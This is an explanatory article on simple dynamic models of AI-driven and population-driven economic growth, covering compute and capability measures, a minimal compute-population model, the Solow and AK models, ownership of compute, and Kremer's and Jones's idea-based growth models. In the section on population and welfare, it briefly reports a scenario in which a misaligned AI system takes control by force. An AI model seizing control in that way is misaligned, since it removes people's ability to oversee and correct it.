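# Simple dynamic models of compute-driven and population-driven growth under transformative AI

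## Stocks, flows and the four quantities the models track

Simple dynamic models of transformative AI are small sets of equations that track the computing power behind AI and the size of the human population over time. The modeller specifies how fast each grows and whether either affects the other. Depending on these rules, the result can be abundance, stagnation, the displacement of people by machines, or human extinction.

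"Transformative" has a fairly strict meaning in this literature. Luke Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* explains that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, uses the term for AI that sets off "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. According to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), AI surveillance might permanently strengthen authoritarian governments against dissent and still fall far short of an industrial revolution. Other definitions are looser, and *Beyond the AI Hype*, from the Centre for Future Generations, found some that cover even the smaller reorganisations of industry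 already under way. The *Takeoff speeds report*, a long study of how fast AI might advance, suggests quantifying transformative change as a roughly tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth. A rise from 3% to 30% a year would cut the time an economy takes to double from about 23 years to under three.

LessWrong's entry *Transformative AI* notes that the term refers to AI's effects on humanity, not to any particular skill. A model can therefore show whether AI is transformative only if it includes people and some account of how they fare, as well as machines.

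### A rule for the next step

A stock is a quantity that exists at a given moment, and a flow is the rate at which a stock grows or shrinks. The standard example is population, which IEEE's *System Dynamics* lists as a stock with births and deaths as its flows. Only flows can change a stock, which is why Ford (2019) describes stocks as "the memory of a system" in *A system dynamics glossary*.

The rule that moves a model forward is short:

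new stock = old stock + (inflow − outflow) × length of the time step

A town of 1,000 people with 30 births and 20 deaths a year per 1,000 residents has 1,010 people after one year. The flows are then slightly larger, at 30.3 births and 20.2 deaths, so after two years the town has 1,020.1 people. A computer repeats this calculation for every stock in the model at each time step.

The town also contains feedback, which means that a change's effects go on to influence its cause. More people have more births, which add more people, forming a reinforcing loop. If crowding also raised the death rate, that would be a balancing loop, which slows growth as the town fills up. *What is System Dynamics Modeling?* (Naugle, Langarudi and Clancy, 2023) adds that every feedback loop must logically pass through at least one stock, because otherwise a variable would have to hold several values at the same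 instant.

### Compute and capability

Compute is the computing power available to train and run AI systems. Chips differ, so *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, converts them all into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, using each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second. The world's stock of compute had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by early 2026. The flow is the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which Epoch AI finds has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The stock grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026. The two rates are close because when a flow grows at a steady percentage for long enough, the stock it feeds eventually grows at the same percentage.

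Some models instead use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a single AI model. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A modeller who uses a published "growth rate of compute" has to know which of these quantities it describes.

Capability, meaning what AI systems can do, is much harder to measure. Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives a model a higher score for doing better on harder tests. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the evaluation group METR, instead reports the length of task that an AI agent is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Since May 2026, METR has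 warned that its results above 16 hours are unreliable.

The same progress can look linear on one of these scales and exponential on the other, so the claim that capability "grows exponentially" is partly a claim about the scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, models capability as a constant times the logarithm of training compute, plus a term for algorithms. Every tenfold increase in compute then adds the same number of points, so exponential growth in compute produces a straight line over time. METR found that an exponential curve fits its time horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line does.

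Dynamic models mostly get round this by counting AI labour, the amount of work AI systems can do, often as a number of human-equivalent workers. The *Takeoff speeds report* splits this count into the share of cognitive tasks AI can readily perform, weighted by what people earned from each task in 2020, and the number of copies the available chips can run. An AI that can do half of all tasks replaces hardly anyone if there is only enough compute for one copy. The report also gives a rough conversion between chips and human brains. A common estimate puts the brain at 10^15 operations per second (to the extent that this is a meaningful concept), and an older Nvidia chip, the A100, delivers about 10^14 for a dollar an hour. Matching one brain's computation would then take ten chips, at a total of ten dollars an hour.

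That exchange rate is the main reason modellers tie capability to compute. Once AI can do a job, doubling the chips doubles the number of AI workers. *Introduction to "The Economics of Transformative AI"* describes the wider change as a move from an economy where human intelligence is the bottleneck to one where intelligence is easy to reproduce.

There is also evidence for the link in training. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to compute, which grew close to 5,000-fold over the period it covers. Algorithmic improvements shared by all developers made compute 7.5 times as productive. Multiplying the two gives a 37,500-fold rise in effective compute, with raw compute accounting for about four-fifths of the rise on a logarithmic scale.

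The link still leaves out a lot. The same study found that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need to reach a given capability. Below the frontier, the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by as much as 8,000-fold. Compute is therefore a fair proxy for the capabilities of the best model, but a poor one for those of a cheap model. Data also matter, though nobody has cleanly isolated their contribution. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tried to attribute past efficiency gains to individual innovations and was left with a 6.5-fold gap. Better selection of training data is one of several possible explanations. The paper also found that many gains depend on scale, so some apparent progress in algorithms may result from larger compute budgets. This is a problem for any model that multiplies compute by efficiency as if the two were independent.

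### Population and welfare

Human population is the easiest of the four quantities: a headcount. Welfare, meaning how well people's lives go, has no agreed unit. Modellers usually take income or consumption per person as a stand-in and put it through a welfare function, a formula that turns a whole path of population and consumption into one number. The simplest version is

total welfare = number of people × average welfare per person

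The models tie welfare to population because, if average welfare per person stays fixed, total welfare grows exactly as fast as the population and falls to zero if the population does.

Average welfare can change, so total welfare can rise even as population falls. If population falls from eight billion to four billion while average welfare rises from 1 to 3, total welfare rises from 8 billion to 12 billion. Changes in income or ownership can move total welfare and population in opposite directions. Average income doesn't capture the effect of ownership. If ten people share an income of 100, the average is 10 whether each gets 10 or one gets 91 and the others get 1 each. Ownership of compute is already concentrated, with five companies holding 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A model with a single stock of "compute" doesn't specify who receives the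 income from it.

Power is even harder to see in such figures. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses gross domestic product to measure AI's impact because it tends to go along with military strength and technological progress, but warns that economic signs may appear long after dangerous capabilities do. In its extreme case, regulation keeps AI almost entirely out of the economy, so population and income would both look normal until a misaligned system takes control by force.

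### Four ways to grow

The models use four basic growth laws. In the equations below, x is the size of the stock, dx/dt is its rate of change, and a, g, k and K are constants.

Linear growth adds the same amount every year: dx/dt = a. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year: dx/dt = g·x. Logistic growth is almost exponential at first, then slows as the stock nears a ceiling K: dx/dt = g·x·(1 − x/K). Pierre-François Verhulst published this equation in 1838 to describe populations. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the size of the stock. The simplest case is dx/dt = k·x², where doubling the stock doubles its percentage growth rate.

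The runs below all start at 100 and grow by about 10 a year at first (a = 10, g = 0.1, K = 1,000, k = 0.001).

| Years elapsed | Linear | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 150 | 165 | 155 | 200 |
| 9 | 190 | 246 | 215 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 272 | 232 | infinite |
| 20 | 300 | 739 | 451 | – |
| 50 | 600 | 14,841 | 943 | – |

The hyperbolic run follows x = 100/(1 − 0.1t), which goes to infinity as t approaches year 10. No real stock becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world before then. A simulation of the same equation with one-year time steps misses the explosion and gives 613 in year 10.

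After five years the exponential and logistic runs differ by only 10, which is too little to detect in noisy data. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its time horizons, because small changes in data from only the early part of the curve produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

Doubling times show more clearly which growth law applies. The exponential run doubles every 6.9 years. The linear run takes 10 years to double, then 20, then 40. The hyperbolic run takes 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. Using David Roodman's data, the *Takeoff speeds report* gives world output a doubling time of 539 years in 1500, 223 in 1820, 83 in 1870 and 33 in 1913, which resembles the hyperbolic pattern. Since then the doubling time has ranged from 15 to 31 years, which is closer to the exponential pattern.

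### Two exponentials side by side

Suppose there is one AI worker for every 1,000 people. The number of AI workers doubles every year, and the number of people grows by 1% a year. The two stocks are uncoupled, meaning that neither appears in the other's equation. Each year the ratio of AI workers to people rises by a factor of 2/1.01, or about 1.98, so they draw level after

t = ln(1,000) / ln(2/1.01) ≈ 10.1 years

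At the start there are 8 billion people and 8 million AI workers. After ten years there are 8.8 billion people and 8.2 billion AI workers, and a year later there are 8.9 billion people and 16.4 billion AI workers. By year 20 there are about 860 AI workers for every person.

If the starting number is a thousand times smaller, at one AI worker per million people, the crossing comes at 20.2 years. This is only about ten years later, because ten doublings make up a factor of 1,024. Keeping the original start but slowing the growth of AI workers to one doubling every two years delays the crossing about as much, to 20.5 years. Doubling human population growth to 2% has little effect, with the crossing at 10.3 years. As long as growth rates stay constant, the timing of the crossing is therefore far more sensitive to an error in the AI growth rate than to an error in the starting level.

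The time AI workers take to draw level therefore depends on their growth rate, and estimates of that rate vary with what one counts. If AI workers multiplied as fast as the world's stock of compute recently did, 2.6-fold a year, they would draw level in 7.3 years. Epoch AI also estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the same year, and at that rate they would draw level in 4.6 years.

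None of these figures is a forecast. The starting ratio was chosen for convenience, and the equations give no reason for the doubling to continue for ten years. The people are unaffected when the lines cross, because the stocks are not coupled as they are in the minimal model that follows. Naugle and colleagues write that models of this kind "simulate the logical consequences of known assumptions". They also caution that a model can mislead its audience when its makers do not discuss where its causal structure came from and how much confidence it deserves.

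Small models can serve as forecasts, but a forecast needs more evidence than a thought experiment. In February 2026, METR published an eight-parameter model by Thomas Kwa that predicts AI will have automated 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. To forecast a date like that, a modeller has to calibrate the model by choosing parameter values that match an actual case, and needs some reason to think the equations will still hold in conditions nobody has yet observed.

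## A minimal model with one stock of compute and one human population

The simplest way to link compute and population is to let people and computers produce output together, then invest part of that output in more computers. The model below does only this. It is an illustration and does not come from a published source, although economists have worked with its parts since the 1950s.

N people each make 1 unit of output a year, and C units of compute each make a units. Total output is

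Y = N + aC

One unit of compute costs one unit of output, which is as much as a person produces in a year. If a = 2, that unit of compute does the work of two people for as long as it lasts. Cheaper chips and better algorithms both raise a and have the same effect in this model.

A share i of output buys new compute, a share d of the existing compute wears out each year, and the population grows at rate n:

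change in C per year = i(N + aC) − d·C

change in N per year = n·N

The coupling runs one way. People's output helps to pay for compute, but compute has no effect on how many people there are.

What matters most is compute per person, k = C/N. Dividing the first equation by N gives i + (ia − d)k. Population growth also spreads the compute over more people, which lowers k by nk a year. Together:

change in k per year = i + (ia − d − n)k

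The first term, i, is the compute that people buy each year out of what they make themselves. The bracket describes what each existing unit of compute contributes. Its output is enough to buy ia new units, a fraction d of it wears out, and n more units are needed to keep pace with population growth.

If ia is less than d + n, the bracket is negative. The losses mount as k rises, until they cancel the constant inflow i and k settles at

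k* = i/(d + n − ia)

Compute and output then grow at the population growth rate, n, so growth is population-driven. Growth is compute-driven if ia is greater than d + n. Each unit of compute then produces more than enough to replace what depreciates, and k grows without limit. The human contribution becomes negligible, and the growth rate of output tends to ia − d, which does not depend on n. In either case, long-run growth is the larger of n and ia − d.

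### Two runs on either side of the threshold

This example uses i = 0.2, d = 0.3 and n = 0.01, with no compute at the start. These are illustrative values, not estimates. The threshold is where ia = d + n, so a = 0.31/0.2 = 1.55. The table shows one run with a below the threshold and one with a above it.

| Years elapsed | k, a = 1 | Output growth, a = 1 | k, a = 2 | Output growth, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
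| 0 | 0 | 21% | 0 | 41% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 4.0% | 3.2 | 14.1% |
| 20 | 1.6 | 1.8% | 11.2 | 11.3% |
| 30 | 1.75 | 1.3% | 30.8 | 10.5% |
| 50 | 1.8 | 1.0% | 198 | 10.1% |

These figures come from solving the equation exactly. A spreadsheet with one-year steps gives 156 instead of 198 in the last row, because it leaves out the compounding within each year.

Growth slows in both runs. The first computers are a large addition to an economy that has none, and the growth rate then falls towards its long-run value, which is 1% in one run and 10% in the other. Compute-driven growth in this model is therefore exponential in the long run, and it never becomes hyperbolic because *a* stays constant.

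Suppose everyone stopped working in year 50, and a fifth of output still went into compute. With a = 1, output would drop by 36% at once. Compute would then shrink by 10% a year, because investment would add 0.2 units for each existing unit while wear would remove 0.3. With a = 2, output would drop by 0.25% and compute would keep growing at 10% a year.

Close to the threshold, the two regimes look alike for a long time. With a = 1.5, k reaches 1.9 after ten years and 7.9 after fifty. With a = 1.6, it reaches 2.1 and 13 at the same points. The first run approaches a ceiling of 20, while the second grows without limit and passes 127 in year 200. Exactly at the threshold, k grows linearly, by 0.2 a year.

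### The Solow model and the AK model

The population-driven regime derives from Robert Solow's 1956 paper *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, which took issue with the Harrod–Domar model, in which production needs workers and machines in fixed proportions. Such an economy stays in balance only if saving happens to add machines exactly as fast as population growth adds workers. Solow let machines and workers replace each other to some degree, which removed the need for this coincidence. In his basic equation, capital per worker rises by the saved share of output per worker and falls by the population growth rate times capital per worker. The equation for k above is the same, with output per worker set to 1 + ak and a term added for wear.

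The usual Solow model has diminishing returns, so each extra machine per worker adds less output than the last. Saving therefore rises more slowly than the stock of machines it has to maintain, until it is only just enough to maintain it. Output then grows at the same rate as the labour force, unless technology improves. The minimal model reaches the same result for a slightly different reason. Each unit of compute always adds a to output, however many units there are, so k settles only because a is too low.

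The compute-driven regime is close to an AK model, named after its production function, Y = AK. Output is proportional to capital, with no diminishing returns and no labour. Growth equals the saving rate times A, minus depreciation. Rebelo (1990), in *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth*, used models of this family to explain why some countries grow so much faster than others. An income tax discourages investment, which permanently lowers the growth rate in an AK economy. He noted that economists usually dismissed the simplest linear version because labour seemed to play no role in it, but this objection is much weaker for an economy in which machines can do all the work.

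Saving affects growth differently in the two models. In his Nobel lecture, Solow (1987) remembered reading that a sustained rise in the saving rate was the key to moving from slow to fast growth, and finding this implausible. His doubt holds in the minimal model below the threshold. With a = 1, raising i from 0.20 to 0.25 lifts k* from 1.8 to 4.2, after which growth returns to 1%. With a = 2, the same change doubles long-run growth from 10% to 20%. Raising population growth n from 1% to 2% doubles long-run growth when a = 1 but doesn't change it when a = 2, where it only spreads the output over more people.

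Both regimes were already in Solow's paper, so they should not be treated as rival theories. One of his examples is a family of production functions, Y = (aK^p + L^p)^(1/p), where L is labour. Setting p = 1 gives the sum used in the minimal model. Solow called this case "perfect substitutability" and set it aside to keep diminishing returns. He worked through p = 1/2 and found that capital per worker rises without limit if the saving rate times a² exceeds population growth. Jones and Manuelli (1990), in *A Convex Model of Equilibrium Growth*, later showed that in such cases returns to capital may diminish but must stay above a floor high enough to keep investment worthwhile. In their model, too, growth slows over time towards a positive limit.

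Economists still use both models. For example, *Data-Driven Automation* (June 2026) simulates wages and output with Solow-style accumulation and switches to an AK simplification to find a planner's best path.

### Why full automation changes the regime

Labour is the one input that an economy cannot manufacture. As BBVA OpenMind explains, automation replaces labour with capital, which can be manufactured. Growth theorists therefore treat the switch from labour-limited to capital-based growth as the core effect of full automation.

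Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe the switch as a change from growing at the minimum of two rates to growing at the maximum. Suppose that reinvestment alone could make capital grow by 10% a year, and that the effective labour force, meaning workers multiplied by their productivity, grows by 3%. When production needs both, the slower input limits output growth to 3%. Once capital can easily replace labour, output grows by 10%. In the minimal model, people and computers can replace each other from the start, so only the maximum applies. The switch there happens when compute becomes productive enough to set the growth rate.

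A model by the economist Joseph Zeira shows why the last few tasks matter so much. In the version that *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* presents, output per person grows in the long run at

g/(1 − α)

where g is the rate of technological progress and α is capital's share of income, which rises as machines take over more tasks. With g at 1%, growth is 1.5% when α is one-third, 3% when it is two-thirds, and 10% when it is nine-tenths. If technology stands still, however, g is zero and so is long-run growth, even with α at 0.99. Only at α = 1 does the formula break down. Labour has then dropped out of production and the economy has become an AK economy, which can grow by accumulation alone.

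This model has limited historical support. Automation has been under way since the industrial revolution, so under this model growth rates and capital's share of income should both have been rising. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* points out that both were fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century. That record fits the Solow regime better, though the US economy was never close to full automation.

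Several models explicitly derive the AK result from robots. Prettner (2017), in *A Note on the Implications of Automation for Economic Growth*, extended a standard model of capital accumulation with robots that can fully replace workers, and found that growth could continue forever without technological progress. Heer and Irmen (2019), in *Automation, Economic Growth, and the Labor Share*, objected that his main findings were invalid because he had not required robots and traditional machines to earn the same return, as they must when savers can invest in either. The minimal model avoids this problem by having only one kind of capital.

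Output can still be proportional to capital when robots and traditional machines must earn equal returns, as Gasteiger and Prettner (2020) show in *Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax*. In their model, traditional machines need human or robotic operators. As machines accumulate, operators become scarce, which would normally bring diminishing returns. But this scarcity makes robots more profitable, so savers buy robots until the two returns are equal again. If traditional machines account for a third of output, the economy always ends up with two operators for every unit of machinery.

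For growth to last, automation has to extend to making the machines themselves. Rebelo found that lasting growth needs a "core" of capital goods that the economy can produce without any input in fixed supply, even indirectly. Trammell and Korinek describe a 2017 model by Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray that makes the same point about robots. If making robots always takes human labour, robots raise the maximum level of output but cannot keep output growing. Growth continues only if, given plenty of capital, one unit of robot work can produce more than one further unit of robot work. The minimal model meets this condition by assumption, because the output from compute can be used to buy more compute.

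The switch can happen without a new invention. In Robin Hanson's 2001 model, which Trammell and Korinek also describe, robots can replace workers from the beginning but are initially too expensive. The price of effective capital halves every two years until robots become worth buying, and growth then jumps from 4.3% to 45% a year. Likewise, in the minimal model, a slow rise in *a* from 1 to 2 would take the economy past the threshold of 1.55 with no visible break at that point. *Perpetual growth, the labor share, and robots* (Nomaler and Verspagen, 2020) calculates an exact threshold for its own model and argues that ongoing technological change may make it reachable.

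### Who owns the compute

Nothing so far determines what people live on. Consider two ownership rules, keeping investment at a fifth of all income in both.

If people own the compute in equal shares, each receives 1 unit from working and ak from compute, and consumes what is left after investment:

consumption per head = (1 − i)(1 + ak)

This starts at 0.8. With a = 1, it reaches 1.8 after ten years and levels off at about 2.25. With a = 2, it reaches 6 after ten years and 317 after fifty.

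Suppose people live on wages and somebody else owns the compute. In a competitive market, employers pay a worker what that worker adds to output. This is always 1, because output is a simple sum, so another person adds the same amount however much compute there is. A fifth of the wage is invested in compute, as if through a tax, but the worker gets no claim on that compute. Workers' consumption per head therefore stays at 0.8 forever in both runs. If the owners paid for all the investment once they could afford to, it would rise permanently to 1.

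Fifty years into the faster run, consumption per head is 317 if the public owns all the compute and 0.8 if it owns none, with the same machines and total output in both cases. If the public owned 1% of the compute and kept that share, consumption per head would be about 4 by year 50, which is more than people get from owning all the compute in the slower run.

Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, argue that labour's share of income declines because an investor can accumulate any number of machines, but a worker can't multiply their own skills in the same way. Labour's share tends to zero under certain further conditions, including robots that can reproduce themselves and savers who are patient enough. In the minimal model, people's work accounts for 36% of output after fifty years when a = 1, and for 0.25% when a = 2.

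How long labour's share takes to decline depends on the tasks that are hardest to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) combines a fixed supply of labour with compute that grows by 22% a year, and assumes that physical tasks need far more compute than cognitive ones. Labour's share stays substantial for a long time but reaches zero by year 100. If compute instead kept growing 2.6-fold a year, as the world's stock recently did, it would reach the year-100 level in about 21 years. If no amount of compute could do the physical tasks, labour's share would never reach zero.

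Ownership can also affect growth, because it determines who saves. In the minimal model, a fifth of all income is invested, including income from compute. Gasteiger and Prettner instead assume that people work when young, save for retirement, and start out with no assets, so all investment comes from wages. Robots hold down wages, and therefore investment, so the economy stagnates even though its production has the AK form.

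The threshold also disappears from the minimal model if wages are the only source of funding for compute. The change in k is then i − (d + n)k, and k settles at about 0.65 however productive compute is.

Jones and Manuelli, in *Finite lifetimes and growth*, found the same obstacle in a broader class of models, where the young cannot afford to buy a large capital stock. They concluded that redistributing income to the young can restore growth. In the wage-funded version of the minimal model with a = 2, this works if wage earners receive more than 77.5% of compute's income and save a fifth of it. Gasteiger and Prettner find that a tax on robots alone can raise the level of income but cannot start lasting growth. They don't claim that stagnation is likely, and they regard the choice between the two accounts of saving as an empirical question.

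### Assumptions that later sections relax

The minimal model is meant to be modified. It assumes that population grows at 1% whether people consume 0.8 or 317, whereas in the oldest growth models income affects population size, and population size affects technology. It also treats the parameter *a* as constant, although better algorithms and AI research would raise it, and a rising *a* can make growth faster than exponential.

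Adding people's output to compute's output is an equally strong assumption. If people and compute are imperfect substitutes, more compute raises wages, so the flat wage in both runs depends on this assumption more than on any of the model's numbers. Later models let people and AI depend on each other, or choose between trade and seizure. How we judge any of these paths depends on how we count welfare.

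The model also leaves out land and energy. At 10% a year, compounded continuously, output would grow 22,000-fold in a century. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* (2020), an earlier version of their review, treats even steady exponential growth as physically impossible to sustain forever. An economy could grow this way for a while, until a resource such as land or energy became too scarce.

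## How population growth drives technology and income

In models of very long-run growth, unlike in the minimal model, people supply ideas as well as labour. Ideas raise output, and for most of history higher output supported a larger population, which in turn produced more ideas. This feedback loop drove growth long before computers existed.

### From Malthus to Kremer

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until the land can only just support it. If farmers get a better plough, income rises and more children survive, but the larger population has to share the same land, which pushes income back down. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) examines a version of this theory in which better technology before the industrial era raised income only temporarily and eventually led to a larger but not significantly richer population.

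Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, put this into equations. Output depends on technology A, population N and a fixed amount of land. If b is land's share of output and the amount of land is set to 1, income per person is

y = A / N^b

Population grows when income is above the level ȳ at which births match deaths, and shrinks when income is below it. Kremer's simplest version assumes that this adjustment is immediate. Income then never leaves ȳ, and technology alone determines population:

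N = (A/ȳ)^(1/b)

With b at one-third, which Kremer considers generous, a 10% improvement in technology supports 33% more people at the old income.

The other half of the loop runs from people to ideas. Kremer assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Everyone can use the result, because one farmer's use of crop rotation doesn't stop another from using it. Economists call such goods nonrival. Twice as many people therefore improve technology at twice the rate:

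growth rate of A = qN

Here q is research productivity per person. By the population equation, each 1% improvement in technology adds about 1/b per cent to the population. Combining the two gives

growth rate of N = (q/b) × N

So the percentage growth rate of population is proportional to population itself. Multiplying both sides by N gives dN/dt = (q/b)N², which is the hyperbolic growth law from the first section.

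The equation describes the world as a whole, or any group of societies that exchange ideas, so it doesn't imply that populous countries should grow fastest. Kremer's example is Belgium, which is rich because it can use technology that people elsewhere invented.

### A million years of data

Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. In his basic regression, each additional billion people is associated with an extra 0.524 percentage points of annual population growth. The last column of the table below applies that coefficient to a few of his dates.

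| Year | Population (millions) | Annual growth until next estimate | 0.524 × population in billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 0.00007% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.089% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

Population accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates in this regression. That figure overstates how well population explains growth, because recent decades have by far the largest values and dominate the fit. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, the share fell to 62%, though the coefficient barely changed. Growth also began accelerating well before industrialization. Population grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, by 0.037% from then to AD 1, and by 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600.

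The historical record is hard to explain by technology speeding up on its own, with each invention making the next one easier and population merely following. Kremer calculated that, without any effect of population, a doubling of technology would have to raise technology's growth rate about eightfold to match the record. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War without any such rise in its growth rate.

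Kremer's other test compares the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island, which rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age. If larger populations invent faster, technology should have advanced further in regions with more land. By 1500 the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmania's density was similar to Australia's, but its people lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and polished stone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer puts the chance that the rankings by technology and land area would match by luck at 1 in 120.

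Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. The model also predicts the regions' ranking better than their actual population densities. When Kremer set its one free parameter to reproduce the Old World's density, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of his estimate. This fit also required population to have about six times the effect it has in his world data. He suggests that differences in land quality and dates of separation may partly explain the mismatch, but accepts that the simple equations may be wrong.

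### The demographic transition

Under Kremer's fitted equation, population would grow from 5.3 billion in 1990 to infinity in about 36 years. That is close to the November 2026 date that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues named in jest in 1960. Actual population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had roughly halved by 2020, as David Roodman notes in an essay for Open Philanthropy.

The demographic transition, the shift to longer lives and smaller families, broke this pattern. Kremer's fuller model includes it by letting population respond to income with a delay. As population rises, technology improves faster, so population has to grow faster still to hold income down. Once population growth reaches its limit, income rises and people choose to have fewer children. Higher wages mean that parents give up more income for the time they spend raising a child, especially as women's earnings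 rise, and education tends to reduce family size too.

Kremer's coefficient gives a rough idea of when this should have happened. Once the world's population reached four billion, in the 1970s, it would have had to grow by 2.1% a year to hold income down. Income had already been rising for well over a century by then, which the delayed response allows for.

Unified growth theory uses one set of equations to explain both the Malthusian era and modern growth. Charles Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999) studies one such model, in which living standards hardly rise for thousands of years, despite better technology and many more people, and then climb sharply.

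After the transition, higher income no longer leads to more people. But ideas still come from people, so population size continues to affect growth.

### Jones's idea equation

Kremer's simple research equation fits the twentieth century badly. If technology's growth rate is proportional to the number of people, a growing population should make income grow faster and faster, and it did not. Jones proposed a more general equation in 1995:

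new ideas per year = δ × R^λ × A^φ

R is the number of researchers, A is the stock of ideas and δ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort, as when two laboratories work on the same discovery. With λ = 0.75, doubling the number of researchers produces only 68% more ideas. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new research. It is positive if they help today's researchers and negative if they leave only harder discoveries to make.

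Dividing by A turns this into a growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β, where β = 1 − φ

If β is above zero, ideas are getting harder to find, meaning each further percentage improvement takes more research. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, explains why the earlier models, which set β to exactly zero, are a special case.

Technology can grow at a steady rate only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. When the number of researchers grows at rate n, the top grows at λn. The bottom grows at β times the growth rate of A. Setting them equal gives

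long-run growth rate of A = λn/β

The research workforce can't grow faster than the population forever, so its growth rate, n, ultimately equals the population growth rate. Long-run growth therefore depends on population growth. With λ = 1 and β = 3, doubling the number of researchers once eventually raises A by 26%, after which growth returns to its old rate. If the number of researchers stays constant, technology keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

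The evidence that β is above zero is fairly strong. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) reviews work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. By the end of the period they studied, each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Their estimates of β range from 0.2 for chips to around 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. Their estimate for the US economy as a whole is about 3.

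US income per person has risen by about 2% a year since the 1950s, and Jones attributes only 0.3 percentage points of that to population growth. He attributes 0.7 points to a rising share of people in research, 0.5 to more education, 0.3 to better use of talent and 0.2 to higher employment. He acknowledges that these are back-of-the-envelope figures. But the sources other than population growth have limits. Years of education, for example, can't exceed a lifetime. Once these sources reach their limits, growth in his model falls to about 0.3% a year.

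Kremer's version of the same calculation is much more optimistic. He assumed that 2% technological growth was the steady result of 1% population growth, and combined this assumption with his historical data. That gives λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, so technology grows twice as fast as population, compared with a third as fast in Jones's calculation. Jones's reading of the twentieth century seems more plausible, because research and education expanded much faster than population.

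His numbers fit the distant past poorly, though. In the Malthusian era, the growth rate of population should be proportional to N^(λ − βb), where b is land's share. With λ = 1, β = 3 and b = 1/3, the exponent is zero, and population growth would never have accelerated. With b = 0.1, which Kremer considers for a version with capital, the exponent is 0.7 and most of the conflict with the historical record disappears.

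Some economists reject the link between long-run growth and population growth. In one group of models, a larger population develops more kinds of products, so the number of researchers working on each stays the same and growth can continue without population growth. Jones objects that this requires the number of products to rise exactly in proportion to population. In another model, by Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), firms run out of improvements to their technology and leave the market, and new firms arrive with technologies that can still be improved. Long-run growth then depends on market incentives.

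### When population shrinks

The United Nations (2024) projects that world population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Its full report, *World Population Prospects 2024*, puts the probability of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. In these projections, China's population falls from 1.4 billion to 633 million by 2100 (IntelliNews, *World population set to peak decades sooner than previously projected*).

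Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asks what his equations imply if the decline never stops. Fewer researchers find fewer ideas each year, and the total number they will ever find turns out to be finite. Income per person therefore approaches a ceiling while the population heads towards zero. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result. If income initially grows at rate g and population shrinks at rate η, the ceiling relative to today's income is

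(1 + g/(γη))^(γ/λ)

where γ is how fast income grows in the long run for each 1% of population growth, about one-third in his estimates.

The run below starts with ten billion people and uses g = 1%, η = 1%, λ = 1 and γ = 1/3.

| Years elapsed | Population (billions) | Income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 50 | 6.1 | 130 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 143 |
| 200 | 1.4 | 153 |
| 500 | 0.07 | 158 |

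Income never exceeds 159. Even if ideas were not getting harder to find (β = 0), the ceiling would be only 272. A population decline of 1% a year is much faster than anything in the UN's global projections for this century. At 0.1% a year, the ceiling rises to 314, though income takes many centuries to get there.

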